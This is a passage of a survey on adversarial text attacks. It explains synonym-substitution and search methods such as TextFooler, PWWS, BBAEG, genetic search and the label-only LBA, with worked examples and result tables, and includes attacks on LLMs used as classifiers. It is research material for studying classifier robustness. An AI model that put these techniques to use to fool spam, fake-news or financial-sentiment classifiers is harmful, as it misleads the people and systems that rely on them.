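The part-of-speech filter helps with words such as "exploit" and "patch", which security papers use as both nouns and verbs. It can't separate opposites such as "encrypt" and "decrypt", because both are verbs, and Eisenhofer and colleagues don't describe a counter-fitting step that would. A general list of antonyms would also miss many pairs that matter in this field, such as "plaintext" and "ciphertext".

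The attack chooses among candidate synonyms at random, so the quality of the whole set matters, not just that of the closest candidate. It allows up to 25 replacements per submission, and the average submission has 7,649 words. If 95 percent of the candidates were acceptable and the choices were independent, all 25 replacements would be acceptable about 28 percent of the time. If 80 percent were acceptable, the figure would be 0.4 percent. These figures do not measure how often anyone would notice the attack, since a reader may well forgive one strange word in a long paper.

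Eisenhofer and colleagues state that the specialist embedding improves the synonyms and makes the replacements hard to spot. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with a general embedding. Their test with human readers combined synonyms with the attack's other visible changes, so it can't show how much the embedding contributed. Synonyms also made only a small share of the changes needed, because 25 swaps alter at most 50 word counts and the attack usually needed to alter hundreds.

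### What a small corpus costs

If its papers are about as long as the submissions, the corpus contains roughly 90 million words. The smallest of the standard GloVe embeddings was trained on about 6 billion words. A smaller corpus makes the vectors noisier, because a word's vector depends on how often other words occur near it, and small counts vary more by chance.

An ordinary word that occurs once per million words appears about 90 times in the security corpus, which gives 900 pairs with a ten-word window. A neighbour that accounts for 1 percent of those pairs should appear 9 times, give or take about 3, an error of a third. In the general embedding's 6 billion words of training text, the same neighbour should appear 600 times, give or take about 24, an error of 4 percent. The general embedding therefore has much better evidence for ordinary vocabulary.

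The balance can reverse for the field's own terms. If a technical term occurs 20 times per million words in security papers and once per 100 million in general text, the small specialist corpus has 1,800 examples of it and the large general corpus has only 60. The specialist vector is then based on more examples, all from the right field.

The number of authors matters as well as the size of the corpus. An embedding trained on the writing of a few hundred researchers reflects their habits, and may place two words close together because one group of co-authors uses both. A similarity threshold chosen for counter-fitted GloVe may also be wrong for a new embedding, because the typical distance between neighbours depends on the corpus and the training settings. Whoever trains a specialist embedding has to choose the threshold again, preferably by checking actual replacements with people who know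 the field.

### Joining specialist and general candidates

Since each kind of embedding is better for different words, an attack can use both. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Textual Adversarial Attack Scheme for Domain-Specific Models*, start from the observation that attacks with general candidates work well on general classifiers but lose much of their power against classifiers trained for one field. They train a second embedding on a corpus from the victim's field and combine its candidates with the general ones:

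S(w) = S_general(w) ∪ S_specialist(w)

Dong and colleagues also use beam search, which continues from several partly altered texts at each step, rather than only from the best one as a simpler search would. They report significant improvements over existing attacks on domain-specific models.

Combining the candidates greatly enlarges the search. If each of five words can be left alone or replaced with one of ten candidates, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible texts. With 20 candidates per word, there are 21⁵, or about 4.1 million. The larger set includes every text in the smaller one, so an attacker who searched it completely would never do worse, even if the new candidates were poor synonyms. Because the wider search can itself raise the success rate, a higher rate is weak evidence that specialist vectors are better at finding synonyms.

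Taking the union also keeps the general embedding's mistakes. "Presenter" remains a candidate for "host" alongside "machine", and the attack may select it if it lowers the classifier's confidence more. An attacker who prioritizes quality could keep only the words found in both candidate lists, but would lose the technical terms that the general embedding lacks. A simple compromise is to use specialist candidates for words that are much more frequent in the field than in general text, and general candidates for the rest.

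Synonyms learned from a specialist corpus matter more when the field's language differs more from ordinary English. Dong and colleagues cite a dataset containing tweets about four South African banks. Customers complaining about a bank use some banking terms, but most of their words have their ordinary meanings. A general embedding should therefore work better on those tweets than on a paper about memory corruption.

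### Adapting a language model to the field

A masked language model can use the surrounding sentence to choose between senses, but its suggestions may still belong to the wrong field. In *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite a film review in which BAE changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the finances are immaculate". In another example, BERT-Attack replaced "top" with "bottom", which fits the field but has the opposite meaning. Their 2023 attack trains BERT further to deal with both faults.

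The first approach continues BERT's original training on text from a related field. For an attack on a classifier of short film reviews, for example, BERT is trained to fill gaps in a separate collection of longer reviews. The approach avoids the classifier's own training set, on the grounds that text too similar to it would be less likely to cause errors.

For the second, they use contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to examples that belong together and different vectors to those that don't. They make two altered copies of each sentence by changing about 20 percent of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. One copy uses synonyms, broader terms and other forms of the same words, all taken from WordNet, and the other uses antonyms. If h is the vector of the original sentence, h⁺ that of the similar copy and h⁻ that of the opposite copy, the loss for sentence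 i is

L = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

where j runs over the sentences in the batch and τ is 0.05. With one sentence in the batch, similarities of 0.90 to the similar copy and 0.85 to the opposite one give a loss of log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.002. The small τ makes the model respond strongly to modest differences, which it needs to do because two sentences that share most of their words start out with very similar vectors.

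Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a BERT classifier of film reviews. In the results below, the naturalness score measures how predictable the altered text is to another language model, and the similarity score combines sentence vectors with the amount of editing. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Training of the model that suggests words | Success rate | Naturalness | Similarity |
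|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary BERT | 56.4% | 0.164 | 0.654 |
| Further pre-training, unrelated text | 57.1% | 0.141 | 0.677 |
| Further pre-training, related text | 56.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |
| Related text and contrastive learning, both at once | 60.6% | 0.179 | 0.848 |
| Related text and contrastive learning, in alternation | 65.4% | 0.176 | 0.792 |

Adapting BERT to the field made the altered reviews more natural by this measure but barely changed the success rate. Most of the gain in similarity came after contrastive learning was added. There is no result for contrastive learning alone, so it might have done as well without the related text. Training on both objectives at once made the suggestions too uniform, while alternating between them made more attacks succeed but lost some similarity.

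The complete method had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 14 of 15 comparisons with PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack. In the other comparison, on an older type of neural network trained on film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 76.0 percent of the time and the complete method 75.4 percent.

However, words from the right field are not necessarily synonyms. The adapted model's ten best suggestions for "performances" include "characters", "effects", "films" and "director". Apart from "performances" itself, only "acting" is close in meaning. The finished attack changed the review to "the script are immaculate", which is ungrammatical and praises a different part of the film. The review is still favourable, so its label is still correct, but a similar swap in a medical report could replace the correct organ with another.

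The training data may contribute to some of these errors. It includes broader terms and other word forms as good replacements, so the model learns to accept changes that lose detail or break the grammar. The data also depends on WordNet, which has limited coverage of technical vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and pairs of everyday sentences, so their results don't show how well it would work in a technical field.

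### Names from medical vocabularies

Medicine has large curated vocabularies, often called ontologies, that record which names refer to the same drug or disease. They can cover phrases and rare terms because an expert has entered each name, so nobody has to infer its meaning from a corpus.

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, took synonyms from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines many medical vocabularies. They tested versions of BERT trained on medical text at marking the names of diseases and chemicals in research articles, a task that classifies words rather than whole texts. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. Replacing the names with synonyms lowered F1 from 0.828 to 0.345 for diseases and from 0.894 to 0.741 for chemicals.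 Typing errors lowered the disease score to 0.360.

The attack did not search for the most damaging synonym, so the fall shows a broad weakness with less familiar names. Part of the fall may come from bad replacements, because the software looked for the "most similar or related words", and a related term may not name a disease at all. The model would then be right to leave it unmarked. In one example, "warfarin" became "potassium warfarin", which is a particular salt of the drug. When Araujo and colleagues added altered texts to the training data, F1 for diseases rose to 0.808 on texts with synonyms and was 0.805 on the originals. The training and test synonyms came from the same source, so the improvement may not extend to names from elsewhere.

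Mondal (2021), in *BBAEG*, built a search around the same idea. The attack can see the victim classifier's confidence but not its internals. It first uses software to find the drugs and diseases in a sentence, and matches them to entries in DrugBank, a database of drugs, and MeSH, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. It then ranks all the words by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each one is deleted, and works down the list:

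1. If the word belongs to a drug or disease name, the attack replaces the whole name with synonyms from the matching entry. For any other word, it tries BERT's ten best suggestions, after filtering them by part of speech and requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.75.
2. If no replacement changes the label, it misspells the word by moving two characters or adding symbols at the start or end.
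3. If that fails and the word contains a number, it writes the number out, as in "twenty-one-year-old".

When several versions change the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the version that most lowered the classifier's confidence and moves on to the next word. Replacing whole names avoids a basic fault of word-by-word attacks, which treat "colorectal adenoma" as two separate words.

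Mondal tested the attack on classifiers that decide whether a sentence mentions a harmful effect of a drug, including BioBERT, a version of BERT further trained on biomedical papers. Two biomedical experts labelled 100 altered sentences from each attack and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. These sentences came from attacks on ordinary BERT, so the ratings do not cover the sentences that fooled BioBERT.

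| Attack | BioBERT accuracy (0.87 before) | Words changed, BioBERT | BERT accuracy (0.85 before) | Naturalness, BERT | Experts' label accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.51 | 9% | 0.59 | 3.55 | 0.78 |
| BAE | 0.48 | 13% | 0.60 | 3.89 | 0.84 |
| BBAEG | 0.45 | 7% | 0.54 | 4.56 | 0.90 |

BBAEG reduced BioBERT's accuracy by 0.42, succeeding on about 48 percent of the sentences BioBERT had labelled correctly. TextFooler succeeded on 41 percent and BAE on 45 percent. BBAEG's advantage over BAE was larger on a set of tweets, where BBAEG reduced BioBERT's accuracy to 0.37 and BAE reduced it to 0.48. Across six classifiers and two datasets, BBAEG reduced accuracy the most in 11 of 12 cases.

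The improvement is clearer in the experts' judgments, which matched the expected label for 90 percent of BBAEG's sentences and 78 percent of TextFooler's. If the true label changed in the remaining cases, about one in five of the TextFooler sentences may not be adversarial examples. The experts' naturalness scale covered both grammar and closeness to the original meaning, so a high rating does not separate the two.

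Specialist synonyms account for only part of BBAEG's success. When Mondal tested parts of the attack separately, replacing words lowered accuracy by an average of 35 points, and moving characters around lowered it by 38. The 35-point drop also includes the effect of BERT's suggestions for ordinary words. The experts found sentences with replaced words more natural than those with misspellings, so the ontologies probably contributed more to the naturalness ratings than to the fall in accuracy.

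One sentence in the study describes a patient given clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, who had a history of "pulmonary eosinophilia", a buildup of white blood cells called eosinophils in the lungs. BAE replaced "eosinophilia" with "disease". "Pulmonary disease" is still accurate, but it could also refer to asthma or lung cancer, and it no longer describes a specific reaction that a doctor might link to a drug. BAE also changed "clozapine" to "hydrochloride", a word found in the names of many medicines. The sentence no longer names a drug, so an expert could reasonably decide that it no longer mentions a drug's harmful effect.

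BBAEG replaced the whole phrase with "Loeffler syndrome", the name that MeSH supplied. This keeps the type of illness and almost certainly the correct label. But doctors often use the name more narrowly, for a short-lived form of the condition that parasites commonly cause, so the replacement may add a claim, as changing "dog" to "spaniel" does. An indexer can safely file both names under one heading so that a search finds all the relevant papers, but a doctor deciding on treatment may need to know which was meant.

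The vocabularies also include names that doctors no longer use. BBAEG changed "schizophrenia" to "dementia praecox", a term that psychiatrists gave up in the early twentieth century, and "clozapine" to its Latin name, "clozapinum". Both replacements preserve the meaning, but they would look strange together in a modern case report. A specialist embedding would be less likely to suggest them, because recent papers seldom use them. An attack could combine the two methods by taking names from an ontology and discarding those that are rare in current writing.

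### Companies that know the word list

Evidence from finance shows that people outside the laboratory adjust their wording for machine readers. Investors use programs that count positive and negative words in company reports. *Management Sentiment Analysis*, an online guide, explains that general word lists work poorly on these reports. "Liability", for instance, sounds bad in conversation but is a routine entry on a balance sheet. In 2011, the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists made for financial text, which became a standard tool for investors and academics. Any company could then look up which words would count against it.

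Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, tested whether companies had reacted. They used computers' past bulk downloads of a company's filings to estimate how many machines read them. As a check on this measure, they found that companies expecting more bulk downloads also produced filings that software could process more easily, while other downloads had no meaningful relation to ease of processing.

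They then compared words on the 2011 negative list with words that an older, general dictionary from Harvard classes as negative. Companies expecting many machine readers used fewer of the listed financial words, but only after 2011. Their use of the Harvard words showed no such break. Cao and colleagues measured the change with a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect = (H_after − H_before) − (L_after − L_before)

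H and L are the average use of the financial list's negative words minus the use of Harvard's, for companies with high and low machine downloads respectively. In an invented example, if this difference fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the high group and from 0.5 to 0.4 in the low group, the effect would be −0.2. The two groups had followed parallel paths until 2010, so the gap is less likely to be just the continuation of an earlier trend.

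The Harvard comparison also helps to rule out that these companies had less bad news, since better news should reduce both kinds of negative word. But it does not show that they used synonyms, because a company can also avoid a listed word by rewriting the passage or leaving the point out. Omitting a risk would change the information investors get from the filing, so a more favourable score might then correctly reflect the less candid text.

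Companies also had reasons to limit the practice. In the version published in 2023, Cao and colleagues report a stronger effect among companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside financing, and among those with less to lose, such as those at lower risk of being sued.

The pattern continued with BERT. After Google released it in 2018, the negative sentiment that BERT measured in filings fell more at companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI. BERT has no published word list in which a company can look up the words of a draft, so the company has to run the draft through a model and see how the score changes. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of investor-relations departments testing drafts on algorithmic systems in this way.

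## Choosing which words to replace

An attack that has a candidate set for every word still has to decide which words to change and what to change them to. Suppose it may replace 20 words of a text and has 10 candidates for each. For W words with T candidates each, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of possible altered texts as

(T + 1)^W − 1

which here is 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. An attacker testing a million texts per second would need about 21 million years to try them all. Allowing at most three changed words cuts the number to 1,159,200. That is manageable for someone with a copy of the classifier, but not for someone who has to submit every text to a platform.

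How much a replacement lowers the classifier's confidence depends on the rest of the text. Replacing "good", for example, can have a different effect when it follows "not". An attacker therefore can't rely on testing the 200 single replacements separately and combining the best ones. Instead, attacks use shortcuts that test a tiny share of the combinations, and these can miss a successful text even when one exists.

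### Word importance

The most common shortcut is to find the words that matter most to the classifier and change those first. Jin and colleagues measure a word's importance by deleting it and seeing how far the probability of the correct label falls:

I(w) = P(correct label | text) − P(correct label | text without w)

If deleting a word changes the label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. With two categories, this doubles the score, so such words always go to the top of the list.

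Other attacks blank out the word but keep its place in the text. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) replaces the word with an unknown word whose vector is all zeros, and defines the original word's saliency as the resulting fall in probability. An attacker with white-box access can instead use the size of the gradient at each word. As Roth and colleagues point out, this takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas deletion takes a separate query for every word.

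Scoring words by deleting them one at a time can underrate words with similar meanings. In "a dreadful, awful film", the classifier's confidence may stay high when either adjective is deleted, so both look unimportant even though replacing them together would change the label. This method can also rank a word too highly when it has no usable replacements.

Yoo and colleagues compared ranking words with replacing them in random order. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with candidates from counter-fitted GloVe, ranking by deletion succeeded 33.7 percent of the time and random order 29.9 percent. The random attack needed 61 queries on average, against 189, because it used none for ranking. The clearer benefit of ranking was that it changed fewer words. On reviews that every search method attacked successfully, deletion ranking changed 6.9 percent of the words and random order 8.2 percent.

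### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, needs the classifier's confidence scores but no access to its internals. It works as follows:

1. It submits the original text, then submits it again with each word deleted in turn, and calculates every word's importance.
2. It sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
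3. For the most important remaining word, it takes candidates from the counter-fitted embedding and discards those that fail its part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks.
4. It submits one version of the text for each candidate left.
5. If any version changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text and stops.
6. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, provided one lowers it at all, and goes back to step 3 with the next word. If it runs out of words, the attack fails.

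In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "A tedious thriller that wastes its cast" negative with probability 0.92. Deleting "tedious" lowers this probability to 0.55, so the word's importance is 0.37. Deleting "wastes" lowers it to 0.71, for an importance of 0.21, and the other words score close to zero. TextFooler therefore starts with "tedious", which has two candidate replacements. "Slow" gives a probability of 0.61 and "leisurely" gives 0.44. Since 0.44 is below one half, the label changes to positive and the attack stops after ten queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and two for the candidates.

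"A leisurely thriller that wastes its cast" is still an unfavourable review, so it counts as an adversarial example. But "leisurely" is the kinder of the two candidates. A search for the lowest probability of "negative" tends to pick words that are in fact less negative, which is one way synonym attacks drift from the original meaning.

If "leisurely" had given 0.52 instead, TextFooler would have kept it and moved on to "wastes". It never returns to a word it has already changed, even if a different choice there would have worked better with a later replacement. This is a greedy search, and it needs relatively few queries because their number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

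Jin and colleagues first released their results in 2019, when BERT was a year old. These are their figures for BERT:

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News stories by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
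| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older kinds of neural network did worse. One fell from 89.2 percent accuracy to zero on full-length film reviews, with 3.5 percent of the words changed. On the last dataset, Jin and colleagues found it easy to get real news labelled fake and much harder to get fake news labelled real. A disinformation writer cares about getting fake news labelled real, so an average over both directions is a poor measure of how useful the attack would be to that writer.

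Many later attacks used TextFooler as their baseline. Its figures were striking at the time, but they depend on a loose standard for what counts as a synonym.

### PWWS, beam search and genetic search

PWWS stands for probability weighted word saliency. Before changing anything, it tests every candidate for every word. It notes the best candidate for each word and how far that candidate lowers the probability of the correct label. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how it then ranks the replacements by combining this gain with the word's saliency. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, the two are multiplied:

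priority(w) = saliency(w) × largest fall in probability from replacing w

Suppose "tedious" had a saliency of 0.37 but its best candidate lowered the probability by only 0.05, while "wastes" had a saliency of 0.21 and a candidate that lowered it by 0.20. PWWS would give them priorities of 0.0185 and 0.042 and begin with "wastes", while TextFooler would begin with "tedious". PWWS avoids changing important words that have no good replacement, but it has to run extra tests.

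Full greedy search doesn't rank the words first. In each round it tries every candidate at every position and keeps the single best text. With 20 words and 10 candidates each, the first round takes 200 queries and the second 190. Beam search does the same but keeps several texts, so with a beam of eight the second round takes up to 1,520 queries. Keeping more texts helps when the best first replacement isn't part of the best combination. Suppose one replacement lowers the probability to 0.60 and no second replacement gets it below 0.55, while another lowers it only to 0.65 but reaches 0.45 when combined with a third. Greedy search keeps only the 0.60 text and misses that combination, which beam search can find if the 0.65 text is among those it keeps.

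Genetic search works on a whole population of altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues used it in their 2018 attack, and Yoo and colleagues ran a version with 60 texts for up to 20 generations:

1. The program makes each starting text by picking a word at random and giving it the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label.
2. It scores the population, stops if the best text fools the classifier, and otherwise carries that text over unchanged.
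3. It draws pairs of parents, favouring texts with better scores, and builds each child by taking every word at random from one parent or the other.
4. It makes one more replacement in each child and returns to step 2.

Mixing parents lets the search combine useful replacements found separately. Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population of texts, but moves each text towards its own best earlier version and towards the best text found so far in the population.

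### What a better search is worth

A new attack often changes both the search method and the limits on replacements, so a higher success rate could be due to either. Jin and colleagues reported higher success for TextFooler, which uses greedy search, than Alzantot and colleagues had for genetic search. But TextFooler also had looser limits, so this may not mean that greedy search is better. Morris and colleagues put TextFooler's minimum word similarity at 0.5 and the genetic attack's at 0.75.

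Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both searches under the same limits, against BERT on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews:

| Limits on replacements | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's own | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
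| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic search was the more successful of the two, contrary to what the earlier papers had implied, but it used over 40 times as many queries. Under the stricter limits its lead is at most 14 reviews, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion. Tightening the limits clearly lowered the success rate of both searches, by about 80 percentage points each, while switching from one search to the other changed it by less than four.

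Yoo and colleagues extended the comparison to more search methods and three sources of candidates. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Search | Counter-fitted GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
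| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam of eight | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Changing the source of candidates while keeping the same search moved the success rate by 42 to 60 points, compared with 17 to 24 points for changing the search while keeping the same source. The high rates with HowNet don't show that it supplies better synonyms, because Yoo and colleagues required a minimum word similarity only for the GloVe candidates. They assumed that words from a curated database would already be close in meaning. Chiang and Lee's later count of wrong-sense synonyms from WordNet gives reason to doubt that assumption.

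Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source, genetic search beat beam search with a width of eight only once, and it used more queries in 11 of them. The finding by Morris and colleagues therefore does not make genetic search the best choice. Beam search also changed the fewest words. Its disadvantage is that the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, which matters mainly for long texts such as full reviews. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts, and ranking words by importance for long texts or small query budgets.

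Filters can distort comparisons between two attacks even when both start from the same candidates. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the language model in the genetic attack removes about 65 percent of the candidates on average, while PWWS has no such filter. If each of 20 words can be kept or replaced, cutting the candidates per word from 10 to 3.5 reduces the number of possible combinations by a factor of about 58 million. A lower success rate for the genetic attack would then be weak evidence that its search is worse.

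Papers also report different quantities. Some give the success rate, and others the classifier's accuracy after the attack, which also depends on how accurate it was before. The second can be converted into the first:

success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

For TextFooler on one-sentence film reviews, this gives (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0, or 86.6 percent. Morris and colleagues rebuilt the attack with an open-source toolkit and got 91.1 percent on the same kind of reviews. A difference of four or five points between two papers may therefore come from the set-up alone.

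### A genetic attack from 2026

The same difficulty affects GAversary, the attack by Singh and colleagues. It stores each altered text as a list of changes, such as "word 2 becomes 'apples'", and starts with up to five random changes per text. A child inherits each of its parents' changes with a probability of one half. To make a new change, the program picks a word at random, hides it, and uses GloVe to find words that suit the four words on either side. It then keeps the one that moves the classifier's scores furthest, so the attack needs scores as well as labels.

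Singh and colleagues tested it on one-sentence film reviews and news stories, against BERT and two older networks, and compared it with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by gradient. The study set no fixed query budget. Against BERT the results were:

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (84.2% before) | A2T | 59.8% | 29% | 12.0% | 18 |
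| Film reviews | BAE | 36.5% | 57% | 13.7% | 63 |
| Film reviews | GAversary | 19.5% | 77% | 20.7% | 133 |
| News stories (95.1% before) | A2T | 82.9% | 13% | 7.7% | 27 |
| News stories | BAE | 81.6% | 14% | 7.3% | 123 |
| News stories | GAversary | 73.2% | 23% | 12.3% | 218 |

The success rates here are calculated from the accuracies using the formula above. GAversary did best in every comparison, and on film reviews it reduced the accuracy of one of the older networks from 76.8 to 5.8 percent. But it changed well over 50 percent more words than BAE, and it doesn't restrict replacements by part of speech or similarity of meaning. The other attacks weren't tested with the same freedom, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from the genetic search.

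Some replacements are good, such as "ultimate" for "final" in a story about the final frontier of tourism. In the same story, "Congress" became "Senate", which makes the headline less accurate, and in a film review "over the screen" became "over per screen". Singh and colleagues also found city names and abbreviations swapped for others of the same kind, because an embedding places "Melbourne" near other Australian cities. They suggest that name-recognition software could prevent this.

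### When the attacker sees only the label

Word importance is nearly useless to an attacker who sees only labels, since deleting a word such as "tedious" from the invented review leaves the label unchanged. Label-only attacks usually replace words at random until the label changes, then repair the text. The random replacements need few queries but damage the text a lot, and the repairs use the remaining queries. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks waste queries during the repairs because they settle each word position in turn without revisiting it.

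Their attack, LBA, adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method for drawing examples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. LBA picks one of the positions changed at the start and proposes a random synonym for it. It then gives the proposed text a score

π = A × Q

in which A measures how promising the position is and Q the quality of the text. Q combines sentence similarity (weight 0.25), the reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and predictability under a language model (0.10). A depends on how often changes at that position have gone with a wrong label so far. It uses the exponential of this count, so a position with two more such cases than another gets e², or about 7.4 times, the weight.

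LBA compares the proposal's score with that of the current text, adjusting for their similarity to the original. Without that adjustment, a proposal that scores half as high as the current text has an acceptance rate of 0.5. LBA accepts a proposal if its rate exceeds a random number, so it sometimes accepts a lower-scoring text and can escape a local optimum. These calculations don't require the victim classifier, which LBA queries only for the proposals it accepts. If the classifier mislabels the text, LBA tries to restore more of the original words.

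Guo and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each of four datasets, with budgets based on the number of queries TextFooler typically needs. The results against BERT for the smallest and largest budgets were:

| Texts | Queries allowed | Success rate | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
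| News stories | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| News stories | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Film reviews, full length | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| Film reviews, full length | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

All five label-only attacks in the study have the same success rate, because they use the same random start and only that start determines whether they succeed. LBA changes fewer words than the others. This advantage is largest on long texts, and on short texts it shrinks as the budget grows.

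TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7 percent of the one-sentence reviews within 50 queries, even though it had access to the confidence scores, because it uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words of an average review and then tests candidates one word at a time. The random start used by label-only attacks can change many words in a single query. On long reviews, LBA's final texts also had fewer changed words than TextFooler's at the largest budget, because LBA uses its remaining queries to undo unnecessary changes, while TextFooler stops at its first success.

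Guo and colleagues also attacked three general-purpose language models used as classifiers, with the smallest budgets. The success rates on one-sentence film reviews and Yelp reviews were 89.6 and 63.1 percent for LLaMA 2, 96.6 and 74.7 percent for Vicuna, and 71.7 and 50.7 percent for a model listed as GPT-4o. The version name given for that last model is that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Against the GPT model, LBA had to change 22.3 percent of the words in Yelp reviews, or about 34 words in an average-length review.

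Many of the altered texts may no longer have their original label. Ten volunteers judged the sentiment of 50 LBA-altered texts from each of two datasets. Their answers matched the original label 90.6 percent of the time for full-length film reviews, but only 70.4 percent for single sentences, where each changed word carries more of the meaning. Even a replacement that preserves the label can be absurd. LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks" in one restaurant review, which LLaMA 2 then classified as negative.

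## Language models that write text containing chosen words

A synonym attack can introduce a word only where the text has something similar to replace, but a language model can write a new sentence containing the word or reword a whole passage to include it. Both uses of a language model give an attacker many more texts to choose from than synonym substitution does, but they can change the text's meaning in different ways.

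### Adding text and rewriting text

Added text usually looks out of place before it changes the correct label, but not always. Adding "None of this happened" to the end of a false news story turns it into a retraction, and adding 300 words on banking after 100 words on football may turn a sports story into a business story.

When a language model rewrites a text, there is no added passage to stand out, but the model can drop, soften or invent claims. For example, it might change "The minister resigned" to "The minister reportedly considered resigning". The new sentence is fluent, but it may be true even if the original is false, so a classifier that changes its answer is not necessarily wrong.

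Making a language model include chosen words matters most when an attacker adds text to fool a classifier that counts words, because the attacker can work out which counts to raise, as in the early attacks on spam filters.

### Getting a model to use the words

Let c be the text before the insertion point, y the new text of T words, and R the set of required words. The attacker looks for the y that maximises

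log P(y | c) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and contains at least m of the words in R. Here p is the language model's probability for the next word. If m equals the size of R, the text has to include every required word. A smaller m leaves room to pick the ones that suit the passage. When the classifier reduces words to stems before counting them, any form of a required word will do, so the model can write "attested" where "attestation" would not fit.

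A common measure of fluency is perplexity, exp(−log P(y | c) / T). A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. If an ordinary ten-word continuation has a log-probability of −30 and one with three required words has −42, their perplexities are e³, or about 20, and e^4.2, or about 67.

Steering a language model toward chosen words takes much less computation than generating many continuations and keeping the ones that contain those words. If each of three words appears in one continuation out of 100, independently of the others, only one continuation in a million contains all three.

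Fine-tuning a model on texts from one field, as Zhang and colleagues did with BERT, makes that field's words more likely. Suppose a general model gives "enclave" (a protected area of a processor) a probability of 0.0001 after "the code runs inside a secure", and a model fine-tuned on security papers gives it 0.05. The word's log-probability rises from −9.2 to −3.0. Fine-tuning doesn't make the model use any particular word, and it helps little if the required words come from another field.

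A more direct method raises the probability of required words as the model writes. It multiplies the probability of each required word by e^b and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p′(w) = p(w) e^(b·r(w)) / Σᵥ p(v) e^(b·r(v))

where r(w) is 1 for a required word that has not yet appeared and 0 for any other word. If the required words together have a probability of 2 percent at some point in the sentence, a b of 2 raises it to 13 percent and a b of 4 raises it to 53 percent. At the higher setting, more than half the words chosen at such points are required words, whether or not they fit, until the list runs out. At the lower setting, the text may end with some of them still missing.

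The same trade-off appears when a program compares finished texts by the score

log P(y | c) + b × (number of required words in y)

The ordinary continuation above scores −30 and the one with the required words scores −42 + 3b, so the program selects the second only if b is greater than 4. At b = 4, each required word makes up for the text being e⁴, or about 55, times less probable.

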